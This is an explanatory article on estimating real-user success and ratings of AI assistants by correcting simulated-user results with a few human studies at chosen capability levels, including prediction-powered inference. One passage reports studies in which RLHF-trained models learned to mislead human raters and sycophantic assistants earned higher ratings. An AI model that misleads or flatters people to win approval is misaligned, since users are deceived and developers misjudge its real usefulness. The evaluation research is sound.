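# Correcting simulated-user results with a few real-user measurements at chosen capability levels

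## What is combined, and why capability matters

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to an AI assistant, rates the assistant, or both. Developers use simulated users to test customer-service agents, tutors and writing aids, mainly because conversations with people are slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each maths-tutoring conversation with a person and $6.50 for each document-writing one. The same kinds of conversation with their best simulated users cost about ten cents each.

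Simulated results differ from real ones. To correct for this, a developer can run studies with people on a few versions of the assistant, measure how far off the simulated results are for those versions, and use the measurements to try to correct the simulated results for versions that no person has tested. This requires fewer studies with people, but the error may change as the assistant improves, which would make a correction measured on one version wrong for the next.

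### The two jobs of a simulated user

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, distinguish two jobs that simulated users do, writing the user's side of the conversation and evaluating the assistant's performance. Dou and colleagues formalise the same split with a user simulator, an assistant and a separate rater. At each turn, the simulator writes a message based on its information about the user, a description of how that user writes, and the conversation so far. The assistant replies without access to the user's private information. If it had all of that information from the start, it could finish the task without a conversation. When the conversation ends, the rater scores either the exchange itself (interaction quality) or what it produced, such as the finished letter or the answer to the maths problem (outcome quality).

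A judge is a language model that grades a finished answer or conversation without taking part in it. Much of the evidence on correcting automated measurements with human ones comes from judges or from simulated survey respondents, which are language models that fill in questionnaires in place of people. Neither talks to an assistant, so this evidence applies only by analogy to language models that write user turns.

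In a real-user study, people both play the user and judge the interaction. Zhou and colleagues did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and retail requests by talking to a customer and working in a database. They replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, keeping the same 165 tasks and the same assistant. Each participant played a customer with a given request, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Afterwards, participants reported in a survey whether the task had succeeded, on a five-way scale with a separate answer for requests that company policy ruled out. They also answered questions about six aspects of the interaction, including efficiency and their willingness to use the assistant again. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

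A real-user measurement is the same quantity measured with people instead of simulated users, on the same tasks and with the same assistant. The people are real, but their needs may not be. The τ-bench participants played a part, whereas those in the study by Dou and colleagues chose a maths problem or a writing topic that interested them. A correction can bring a simulated result into line with what such a study would find, but it can't establish whether the study represents the assistant's eventual customers.

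The two jobs, simulating the user and rating the conversation, can also go wrong in different directions. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users give all the relevant details at once and stay polite when the assistant makes mistakes, which makes the assistant's task easier. Language models that rated the conversations overrated how natural the assistant felt but slightly underrated its task completion. Where one model does both jobs, the final score contains both errors, which may add up or partly cancel. A correction for the success rate therefore gives no information about the correction for a satisfaction rating.

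### The gap and the basic correction

The capability level, c, is the tested assistant's position on a stated scale of ability. The scale may be a benchmark index or a series of versions. A series of versions only ranks the assistants, since the step from version 1 to version 2 may be much larger than the step from version 2 to version 3.

At each level there are two results of interest: S(c), the result with simulated users, and H(c), the result with people. The gap is the difference between them:

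b(c) = S(c) − H(c)

A positive gap means that the simulation flatters the assistant. If the developer has an estimate of the gap, the correction is a subtraction:

estimated H(c) = S(c) − estimated b(c)

The closest published counterpart is in work on simulated survey and experiment participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias function b(x), the expected simulated response minus the human response for a given input x. The researcher learns b(x) from a small set of cases with both kinds of response, then subtracts it from the simulated responses in all other cases. Here, x is the capability level.

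An anchor level is a capability level at which the developer collects both real-user and simulated-user results, and so can measure the gap between them directly. A target level is one at which the developer wants the real-user result but has only simulated data. A transferred correction is estimated at anchor levels and applied at a target level. It depends on a gap model, which is an assumed rule for how the gap changes with capability. The estimate is an interpolation if the target level lies between anchor levels, and an extrapolation if it lies above the highest or below the lowest.

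The following invented example applies throughout. A company has built six versions of a support assistant, at capability levels 0 to 5, and has run all six with simulated users. It has also studied 200 real conversations at level 0 and another 200 at level 4.

| Capability level | Success with simulated users, S(c) | Success with real users, H(c) | Gap, b(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchor) | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
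| 1 (target) | 58% | no data | unknown |
| 2 (target) | 66% | no data | unknown |
| 3 (target) | 74% | no data | unknown |
| 4 (anchor) | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| 5 (target) | 88% | no data | unknown |

At level 2 the simulated rate is 66%. Subtracting the gap from level 0 gives 62%, and subtracting the gap from level 4 gives 54%. If the true gap at level 2 lies between the two measured ones, the real success rate is between 54% and 62%, and the company has to decide where in that range to put its estimate. At level 5 the same subtractions give 84% and 76%, but the real rate is harder to estimate because no study with people measured the gap at a higher level. The gap grew from 4 points at level 0 to 12 points at level 4, and it may have kept growing.

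With 200 conversations, each real-user percentage also has a 95% margin of error of six or seven points either way, so some of the apparent growth in the gap could be chance. For now, it is simplest to treat the table's figures as exact.

### Why one correction may not serve every level

If the company had studied people only at level 0, it would have found a gap of 4 points and might well have called the simulator good enough. It would then have trusted the later results without adjustment, even though the error triples by level 4. Hullman and colleagues call this pattern "validate-then-simulate", where agreement in one setting is taken to justify using unadjusted simulated data in related settings.

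Averaging the gaps does not help either. The mean of 4 and 12 is 8 points, and subtracting 8 from both anchor levels gives 42% and 74%, an improvement of 32 points between the two versions. The uncorrected simulation also shows 32, because subtracting the same number from both levels leaves their difference unchanged. People saw an improvement of 24 points. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives the general result for an experiment in which a machine scores the outcomes of two groups and the researcher applies one pooled correction. The correction cancels when the groups are compared, leaving a bias equal to the difference between their average errors (here 12 − 4 = 8 points). More human measurements make the pooled average more precise but do not shrink that bias.

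An error of equal size at two capability levels cancels when the developer compares them, so a constant error would not affect comparisons between versions, even if each success rate were too high. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much of the error was constant for simulated survey respondents, across countries rather than capability levels. Of the error that six simulators shared, 65% was constant across twelve countries and the rest varied by country. The split could be quite different across capability levels.

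The gap between success rates with simulated and real users probably changes with the assistant's capability, but it could shrink or widen. A customer who states everything at the outset helps a weak assistant that asks poor questions more than a strong one that can draw out the details, so the gap should shrink as assistants improve. But a very weak assistant may fail whatever the customer does. If only a more able assistant can use a complete briefing to finish the task, the gap would widen at first. If success with both kinds of user approaches 100%, the gap must close.

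There is little direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested people with only one assistant, which gives a single anchor level and cannot show a trend. Dou and colleagues collected conversations between people and nine assistants, all models from 2024 or earlier. They then used their best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which were new at the time and which no participant had tried. They were applying human evidence to more capable assistants, but they did not subtract any correction from the simulated results. They relied instead on a rank correlation of 0.7 or more between simulated and human ratings of the earlier models. A rank correlation shows whether two sets of scores put the assistants in a similar order, but not whether the gap between the scores grows. In the invented example, the simulation puts levels 0 and 4 in the right order but overstates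 the progress between them by a third.

### Other scales

In the subtraction, c could also be the difficulty of the task or the skill of the user. Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five bands of difficulty and, within each band, compared success with people to success with simulated users. Dou and colleagues gave each simulated student a profile, drawn from a real student's conversation, that grades the student's grasp of each mathematical concept from "knows well" to "not introduced". A developer could measure the gap at selected grades. Here c is the ability of the assistant, because that is what changes with each release.

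The capability of the model that simulates the user is a separate variable from the capability of the assistant. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators and found that more capable models did not reliably simulate users more faithfully. Below, the simulator stays the same while the assistant changes.

### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians developed the basic idea for cases where easily collected auxiliary data cover everyone but a harder measurement covers only a sample. The textbook chapter *Model-assisted estimation*, for example, estimates the biomass of Eastern Amazonia from satellite readings of the whole region and biomass values for 100 sampled units. Mozer traces the simplest estimator of this family to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Engineers developed a similar correction for computer models. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan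 (2001) fitted a model to physical observations and also corrected for the discrepancy that remained under the best fit. Their approach lets the discrepancy vary with the conditions of the experiment, much as the gap may vary with capability. The chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity*, which explains the approach, defines the discrepancy as reality minus model, so its sign is opposite to the gap's. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) then extended the survey approach to predictions from any machine-learning system. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many easily obtained predictions with a few true measurements and uses the measurements to remove the predictions' bias. *AutoEval Done Right* applies PPI to the evaluation of AI models, with labels from an AI system as the predictions.

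### The order of the work

1. **Fix the quantity.** The developer writes down what to estimate, on which tasks, for which people and along which capability scale. "Success" alone is too loose. In the τ-bench study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had failed to be successes, so the check and the users' verdict are two quantities with two different gaps.

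2. **Check the simulator.** A comparison with some real conversations shows whether the simulated results carry enough information to be worth correcting. After that the developer freezes the simulating model and its prompt. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a switch of the simulating model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, with the assistant unchanged, moved the success rate by nearly 9 points. That is more than the whole change in the gap in the invented example.

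3. **Choose the anchor levels.** The budget for real conversations has to cover both the number of levels and the number of conversations at each.

4. **Collect the data.** People and simulated users work on the same tasks with the same version of the assistant at every anchor level. Target levels get simulated users only.

5. **Correct.** The developer estimates the gap at each anchor level, with PPI where simulated users have covered more tasks than people have, then applies a gap model to reach the target levels and subtracts.

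6. **Test.** Real-user results that played no part in the fitting, ideally from a level of their own, show how far off the corrected estimate is.

7. **Report.** The corrected figure goes out with its uncertainty, the gap model behind it and the effective sample size, which is the number of real-user measurements that would alone give the same precision.

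## Checking whether a simulator is worth correcting

A developer first has to decide which result to correct. The usual candidates are task success, the user's rating of the assistant, and reliance, meaning how often people act on the assistant's answer without checking it. A simulator that predicts one of these well may be no use for another, because they can diverge even within one study. When Zhou and colleagues had people use the τ-bench assistant, the participants judged 33% of the conversations that passed the automatic check to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency and smoothness were nearly the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

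### Why approval is a risky target

User ratings are easy to collect, but their meaning can shift as an assistant changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of. People with limited time judged the models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the share of correct answers did not rise, so a developer tracking approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right (the false-positive rate) rose by 24% on the passage questions and 18% on the programming problems.

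*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar tendency in ordinary conversation. The study brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. Two of the assistants had extra training on the preferences collected in the first study, and people liked those two best. These assistants were also more sycophantic (more given to flattery and undue agreement), by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by a language model. With answer length and other traits held constant, each further point of sycophancy went with a rating about two points higher out of 100, which is a small effect. The study shows what people reward, but it did not test whether the answers were correct, so it does not show that the assistants got worse.

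Simulated users in the same experiment favoured sycophancy about as much as people did. A simulator could therefore match human approval exactly, leaving no gap to correct, without showing the developer whether the assistant had become more useful or only more agreeable. When a task has a checkable result, success is a safer target than approval. Ratings are still worth collecting because they show whether people would use the assistant again.

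### Which errors a correction can remove

Suppose one simulator scores every task ten points too high, while another is right on average but its score on any given task is unrelated to how people do on that task. The first is the one worth correcting, even though its average score is further from people's, because subtracting ten points makes all of its results right. Subtracting a constant can't fix the second, and its results can't help predict how people would do on tasks they haven't tried.

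So the size of the average gap is not enough to decide whether a simulator is worth correcting. The developer also needs to know the gap's sign, how much it varies between tasks and between groups of people, and how closely simulated outcomes follow real ones from task to task. The last of these largely determines how many real-user measurements the simulation can replace, as the next section explains.

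*Lost in Simulation* shows how an average gap can be misleading. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the customer and the assistant, and sorted the tasks by how many runs succeeded. They picked three tasks from each of the six levels, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each with the same assistant, and the benchmark's automatic check scored every conversation. The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants and 50% with simulated users, an average gap of about 5 points.

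The gap was far larger at individual difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, which had failed in all five simulated runs, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, a gap of −31 points. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded 39% of the time, a gap of +21 points. The study summarizes these gaps as a calibration error, the average absolute difference between simulated and real success across levels. For US participants it was 15.1 points. The calibration error measures how large and uneven the errors are, but a developer can't subtract it from simulated results to correct them, because that requires the signed gap at each level.

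Part of the pattern may be an artefact of the sorting. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and would be counted as a 0% task. A fresh set of simulated runs would probably have shown some successes at the hardest level, which would make the gap there smaller. The sorting doesn't explain the excess at the 60% level, where the selection is much less extreme. A developer can avoid the problem by sorting tasks on one set of simulated runs and measuring the gap on another.

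A gap that varies by task is a problem when the mix of tasks changes. If a company corrects its overall success rate by 5 points and then adds harder requests to its test set, the old correction may have the wrong sign. The simplest protection is to use the same tasks in the same proportions at every anchor and target level. Otherwise, the company has to estimate a separate gap for each kind of task, which takes more real conversations.

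The same study found that the gap depends on who the participants are. Success averaged 50.6% among US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% among those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Compared with the same simulated rate of 50%, the gap was about −1 point for the first group and +11 points for the second. If a company recruits mainly from the first group at level 0 and mainly from the second at level 4, its measured gap will grow by several points even if the assistant's improvement has no effect on the gap. The company therefore has to recruit the same mix of people at every anchor level or weight the groups to a fixed mix in the analysis.

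Real-user results also differ from each other by chance. Zhou and colleagues collected three batches of conversations on their 165 tasks, each from different people, and compared the batches with each other. The calibration error between batches was about 8 points. Between simulated and real users, it was 8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just under 10 for GPT-4o, 17 for GPT-5.1 and 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was no worse than that of a new group of people, but without the human comparison it would look like a fault in the simulator. A pilot study should therefore include some tasks that two or more people attempt independently.

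### Whether simulated results follow real ones

The figure people most often quote for a simulator is its correlation with human ratings, which depends heavily on how the ratings are grouped. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, then had simulated users with matching profiles hold conversations on the same problems and topics. They computed rank correlations between human and simulated ratings across single conversations, across 27 groups (each assistant at each difficulty level or document type), and across the nine assistants.

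| Unit of comparison | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The headline correlation of 0.7 or more comes from the middle row. For single conversations the correlation is about half that, partly because people disagree among themselves. In 56% of cases where two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten, so no simulator could match both.

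The bottom row matters most for comparing versions of an assistant, and the two tasks differ there. In document writing, people gave most of the assistants similar ratings, so small errors were enough to change their order. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the same data is 0.93, mostly because both people and simulated users rated one assistant, Phi-3 medium, far below the rest. That simulator can identify a bad assistant but is much less useful for ranking good ones, and successive versions of one product are likely to get similar ratings.

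Dou and colleagues later used simulated users to rank 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 document topics. GPT-5 came first overall, with a tutoring rating of 8.89 out of 10. In document writing, though, 17 of the 18 assistants got interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, so close to the top of the scale that there was almost no room to show differences. If people do see differences between those assistants, subtracting the gap between simulated and real ratings will not recover them unless real users measure that gap for each assistant separately. It is worth plotting the simulated results across all versions before recruiting anyone. If the line is flat, measuring a different quantity or using harder tasks will probably help more than a correction.

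The study also shows how much accuracy is lost in each of the simulator's two jobs, rating conversations and writing the user's messages. When a language model only rated the real conversations, its correlation with human ratings across the 27 groups was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. When simulated users wrote the messages as well, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Kirk and colleagues found a similar loss. They had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile, and rank the same four assistants. They scored agreement with the person's ranking from −1 (reversed) through 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). The model scored 0.22 when it read the person's real conversations and 0.11 when it held its own. People's own ratings agreed with their rankings at 0.57.

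Yet the simulated users in that experiment recovered the overall order of the four assistants, and their estimates of the assistants' strengths correlated with the human ones at 0.98. Individual errors largely cancelled over about 1,855 matched trials. A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence with only four assistants than it would be with many, and a developer who wants an average for a whole population might still accept it. But individual agreement was weak, and pairing a simulated user with the matching person does little to make the human average more precise if the simulated user barely predicts that person's preferences.

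### Comparing the simulator with simpler predictions

A simulator should also predict the human result better than simpler methods do. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. People answered the questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate a user working on the same questions with the same two assistants. For comparison, they also put the questions directly to the assistants, with no user.

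The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on individual questions. Error is the average absolute difference in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: error | Llama 3.1 8B: correlation | Llama 3.1 8B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

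Before fine-tuning, the simulated user was worse than the assistant's own score at predicting which questions people would get right. It didn't make the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their accuracy. Chang and colleagues then trained it on the real conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it predicted better than the assistant's own score for both assistants. The test shows that the improvement carries over to new questions, but not whether it would carry over to a new assistant, because the training conversations involved both assistants.

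Another simple prediction is that nothing changes. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used it in a replication of Rel-A.I., an earlier study in which 50 people saw the start of an AI system's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use the completed answer or look the matter up themselves. The published results give a reliance rate for each of five subjects at three degrees of certainty. In college mathematics, for instance, people relied on 90% of the strongly worded answers and 15% of the weakly worded ones.

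Wang and Hu put the same choice to several open language models. The choice is a single decision without a conversation, so the models resemble simulated survey respondents more than simulated users. None was a leading model of 2026. The most accurate, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. A constant correction could remove some of that error, but not the errors in the differences between subjects, which averaged 8.3 points. For comparing subjects, the simulation was therefore less accurate than simply assuming that people rely on the AI equally in every subject, which gave an error of 4.6 points. A repeat of the human study would be expected to give an error of about 3.5 points. A larger model, Qwen 72B, ordered the 15 rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but missed the differences between subjects by 19.6 points.

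Developers can apply the same test to capability levels. In the invented example, taking the simulated improvement between levels 0 and 4 at face value gives an error of 8 points, while assuming no improvement gives an error of 24, so the simulator passes easily. It might not pass between two neighbouring versions where the real improvement is 3 points, so a developer who mainly wants to compare neighbouring versions should run the test on a neighbouring pair.

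### Choosing and improving the simulator

Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models are not reliably better simulated users. They scored their 31 simulators on an index from 0 to 100 that averages six measures: four of conversational behaviour, one of task outcomes and one of agreement with people's ratings. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored less than Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models tended to do better only in OpenAI's GPT series. The best choice of simulator can also depend on the task. Dou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed human ratings more closely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in maths tutoring, but less closely in document writing.

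A less lifelike simulator can be the better one to correct. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index, near the top, but its calibration error for task success was 17 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, because it wrote and reacted so unlike a customer, yet it had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators. That makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet the more promising candidate for correcting a success rate, though not for studying how customers express frustration.

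The sign of the gap can also depend on the simulator. Most general-purpose models made the τ-bench assistant look better than it did with people, but four models built to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. This is another reason to freeze the simulator before measuring the gap.

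The evidence so far on whether prompting can close the gap is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show annoyance. It became less polite, as they intended, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They tested this one prompt on 50 tasks, so better prompts may exist. In *Lost in Simulation*, an instruction to be less polite reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants.

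*ChatBench* provides better evidence for fine-tuning on real conversations from the same task. But a simulator will usually look more accurate on the conversations it was trained on, so the developer needs other conversations to measure the gap. A developer with a budget for only a few hundred may do better to leave the simulator as it is and use them all for the correction.

### What is known about the gap across assistants

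A developer can check all of this with one assistant, but needs at least two to see how the gap changes between assistants. There is little published evidence on that change. *Lost in Simulation* used only GPT-4o as the assistant, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether weaker or stronger assistants would show a different pattern. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2. When they repeated part of their simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, the order of the five simulators stayed largely the same, but the human data they compared the results with still came from conversations with GPT-5.2. The two studies can't serve as two anchor levels because they also differ in their tasks, participants and simulators.

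*ChatBench* comes closer, because people and simulated users answered the same questions with a strong and a weak assistant. Before fine-tuning, the simulator's error was 19 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3.1 8B. These are absolute errors on single questions, so they do not show whether the average signed gap shrinks as assistants improve. Chang and colleagues do not tabulate that gap for each assistant, but they have released the human data, which others could work from.

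Their results are also relevant to the choice of scale. When the models were tested without users, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. When people used the models, their accuracy differed by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question alone. People sometimes noticed the weaker assistant's mistakes and chose the right answer anyway. Equal steps on a benchmark may therefore correspond to small and unequal steps in real-user results, and a gap model that is linear on one scale may be curved on another.

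The figures from Dou and colleagues allow a rough comparison for seven assistants. The table shows the simulated results in their later ranking minus the human results in maths tutoring. Ratings are out of 10, and correct answers are the percentage of conversations in which the student, real or simulated, reached the right solution.

| Assistant | Rating: people | Rating: simulated | Gap | Correct: people | Correct: simulated | Gap |
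|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | +0.68 | 79% | 51% | −28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | −0.22 | 50% | 46% | −4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | +0.88 | 70% | 64% | −6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | +1.00 | 64% | 76% | +12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | +0.62 | 65% | 84% | +19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | +0.46 | 66% | 76% | +10 |
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | +0.43 | 78% | 76% | −2 |

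The gap in correct answers is negative for the three assistants that people rated lowest, positive for the next three and close to zero for the best. That would fit a gap that first widens and then closes, but the evidence is weak. With about 50 conversations on each side, every gap in correct answers has a margin of error of 17 to 20 points. The real students chose their own problems, while the simulated ones got a fixed set. The human figure for Phi-3 medium leaves out conversations in which it gave the solution away at once, and the two GPT-4o results come from different releases of the model. Chance errors in the human ratings can also affect the order of the assistants, which sorting by a separate benchmark score would avoid. Still, the table doesn't support a constant gap, and the two quantities change differently across the assistants.

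There is also an indirect reason to expect change. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. With people, the user was usually at fault, through a misunderstanding or by carrying out only part of the instructions.

If a new version of the assistant made half as many of those mistakes and nothing else changed, the overall simulated success rate in that study would rise from 50% to about 62%, and the real success rate from 45% to about 52%. The gap would double from 5 points to 10, even though the simulator had not changed. If the new version also got better at catching its users' mistakes, real success would rise more and the gap might shrink. A pilot study with a single assistant would not show which of these cases applies, so even a small pilot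 should include two versions that differ substantially in capability.

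## Correcting the result at one capability level

At an anchor level, the company has real conversations for some tasks and simulated ones for many more. Suppose its test set has several thousand tasks. At level 4, simulated users have attempted all of them, with a success rate of 82%. The company also drew 200 of these tasks at random and gave each one to a different person, with a success rate of 70%. These 200 are the shared tasks, since both people and simulated users have attempted them.

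The 70% is already an unbiased estimate of the real success rate. The simulated results can make it more precise, because they help show whether the 200 tasks were easier or harder than the rest.

### The difference estimator

The simplest correction subtracts the average gap on the shared tasks from the simulated mean on all tasks:

corrected rate = simulated mean on all tasks − (simulated mean on shared tasks − real mean on shared tasks)

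Suppose simulated users succeeded on 84% of the shared tasks and 82% of all tasks. The gap between simulated users and people on the shared tasks is then 84 − 70 = 14 points, and the corrected rate is 82 − 14 = 68%. The randomly drawn shared tasks were 2 points easier than average for simulated users, so the correction lowers people's 70% by 2 points. If the simulated rate had been 82% on both sets, the corrected rate would have stayed at 70%.

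Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and Mozer shows that the basic form of PPI for an average is the same formula. It is unbiased if the shared tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. Over many random draws, the simulated mean on the shared tasks would average out to the simulated mean on all tasks, so those two terms cancel. This leaves the real mean on the shared tasks, which averages out to the real success rate on all tasks. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that this works even with a biased predictor. If a simulator scores every task 30 points too high, both simulated means are 30 points too high, and subtracting one from the other removes the error.

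In practice, the sample can easily stop being random. People who choose their own tasks, as in the study by Dou and colleagues, may well pick easier ones. Participants who give up on hard tasks also skew the sample toward easier ones, even if the company assigned the tasks at random. The company should therefore count an abandoned conversation as a result (usually a failure) and not replace it with an easier task. If it wants more real conversations on some kinds of task than on others, it can still choose at random within each kind and weight the results to match the original mix. Wei and Zhu use a weighted version of the formula for surveys that sample some groups more heavily.

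An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than the human data alone, because subtracting the simulated results also brings in their chance variation. When simulated data are abundant, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(σ_H² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Hσ_S) / n

Here n is the number of shared tasks, σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results across tasks, and ρ is their correlation across tasks. If the standard deviations are equal, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The human data alone have a variance of σ²/n, so the correction improves precision only if 2(1 − ρ) < 1, or ρ > 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, the variance would be 40% larger than with the human data alone.

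At level 4 the threshold is a little lower, about 0.42, because a success rate of 82% has less spread than one of 70%.

The gain also depends on having simulated results for tasks that no person has done. If simulated users had attempted only the 200 shared tasks, the two simulated means would be equal and cancel, leaving the estimate at 70% with its original uncertainty.

### The tuned version

A company can avoid losing precision by giving the simulated results less weight when they follow the real ones poorly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ:

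tuned rate = real mean + λ × (simulated mean on all tasks − simulated mean on shared tasks)

With λ = 0 the simulator has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the difference estimator. The part in brackets averages zero over random draws, so any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. According to Mozer, this too is an older method under a new name, the generalized regression estimator of survey statistics. The value that minimises the variance is

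λ = ρ × σ_H / σ_S

Angelopoulos and colleagues divide this by 1 + n/N, because in their setting the N simulated tasks are separate from the n shared ones. With several thousand tasks the difference is negligible. At the best λ, the variance is σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is what human data alone would give with a sample of

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

At level 4 the standard deviations are 45.8 points for real results and 38.4 for simulated ones. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 200 real conversations give as much precision as 200/0.75, or about 267, would without the correction. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, falls from 3.2 to 2.8 points. The best λ is 0.5 × 45.8/38.4, or about 0.60. With simulated rates of 84% on the shared tasks and 82% on all tasks, the estimate moves from 70% to 70 + 0.60 × (82 − 84) = 68.8%.

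The next table shows how the precision at level 4 depends on the correlation.

| Correlation, ρ | Effective sample size (tuned) | Standard error, tuned | Standard error, difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |

These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of simulated tasks. If the whole test set had 2,000 tasks, the effective sample size at a correlation of 0.5 would be 258, and with 400 tasks it would be 229.

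For yes-or-no results there is a more intuitive way to see what λ does. Suppose the 200 shared tasks came out like this:

| | Simulated user succeeded | Simulated user failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person succeeded | 134 | 6 | 140 |
| Person failed | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

People succeeded on 79.8% of the tasks where the simulated user succeeded and on 18.8% of those where it failed. In the full test set, simulated users succeeded on 82% of tasks and failed on 18%. Weighting the two real rates by these shares gives 0.82 × 79.8 + 0.18 × 18.8 = 68.8%, as before. The difference between the two real rates, 0.61, is λ. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no results in large samples, the tuned estimate is equivalent to this calculation and no other standard estimator has a lower variance.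 For ratings on a longer scale, the relation between simulated and human ratings may not be a straight line, so it can help to estimate the average human rating separately for each simulated rating.

### Why the correlation is limited

A correlation of 0.5 between simulated-user and real-user results is optimistic. When a person and a simulated user do the same task, as in the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, they hold separate conversations with the assistant. The person may misread an instruction, or the assistant may make a mistake in one conversation and not the other. These accidents are independent, so the results can correlate only to the extent that some tasks are reliably harder than others.

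Suppose people succeed 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. A perfect simulator would have the same chance of success as people on every task. Even then, the correlation between single real and simulated conversations would be only 0.19, the same as between two people doing the same tasks. With this simulator, the 200 real conversations would give an estimate as precise as 208 real conversations alone.

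If the company runs many simulated conversations on each task and averages them, the random variation in the simulated results averages out. This raises the correlation to 0.44 and the effective sample size to 247. More simulation can't raise either number further, because each real user still holds only one conversation.

The gap between real and simulated success rates also limits the correlation between single yes-or-no results. With real success at 70% and simulated success at 82%, the correlation can be at most 0.72, even if the simulated user succeeds on every task where the person does.

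Dou and colleagues found correlations for single conversations of 0.36 in tutoring and 0.33 in document writing. At those levels, 200 real conversations would be about as informative as 230 in tutoring and 224 in document writing. These figures are only a rough guide because the correlations are rank correlations.

A judge can do better because it rates the same conversation as the person. If the assistant gives a wrong answer halfway through, both ratings can reflect it. How much this helps depends on what they are rating. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The correlations below are averages over pairs.

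| Quality rated | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.36 |

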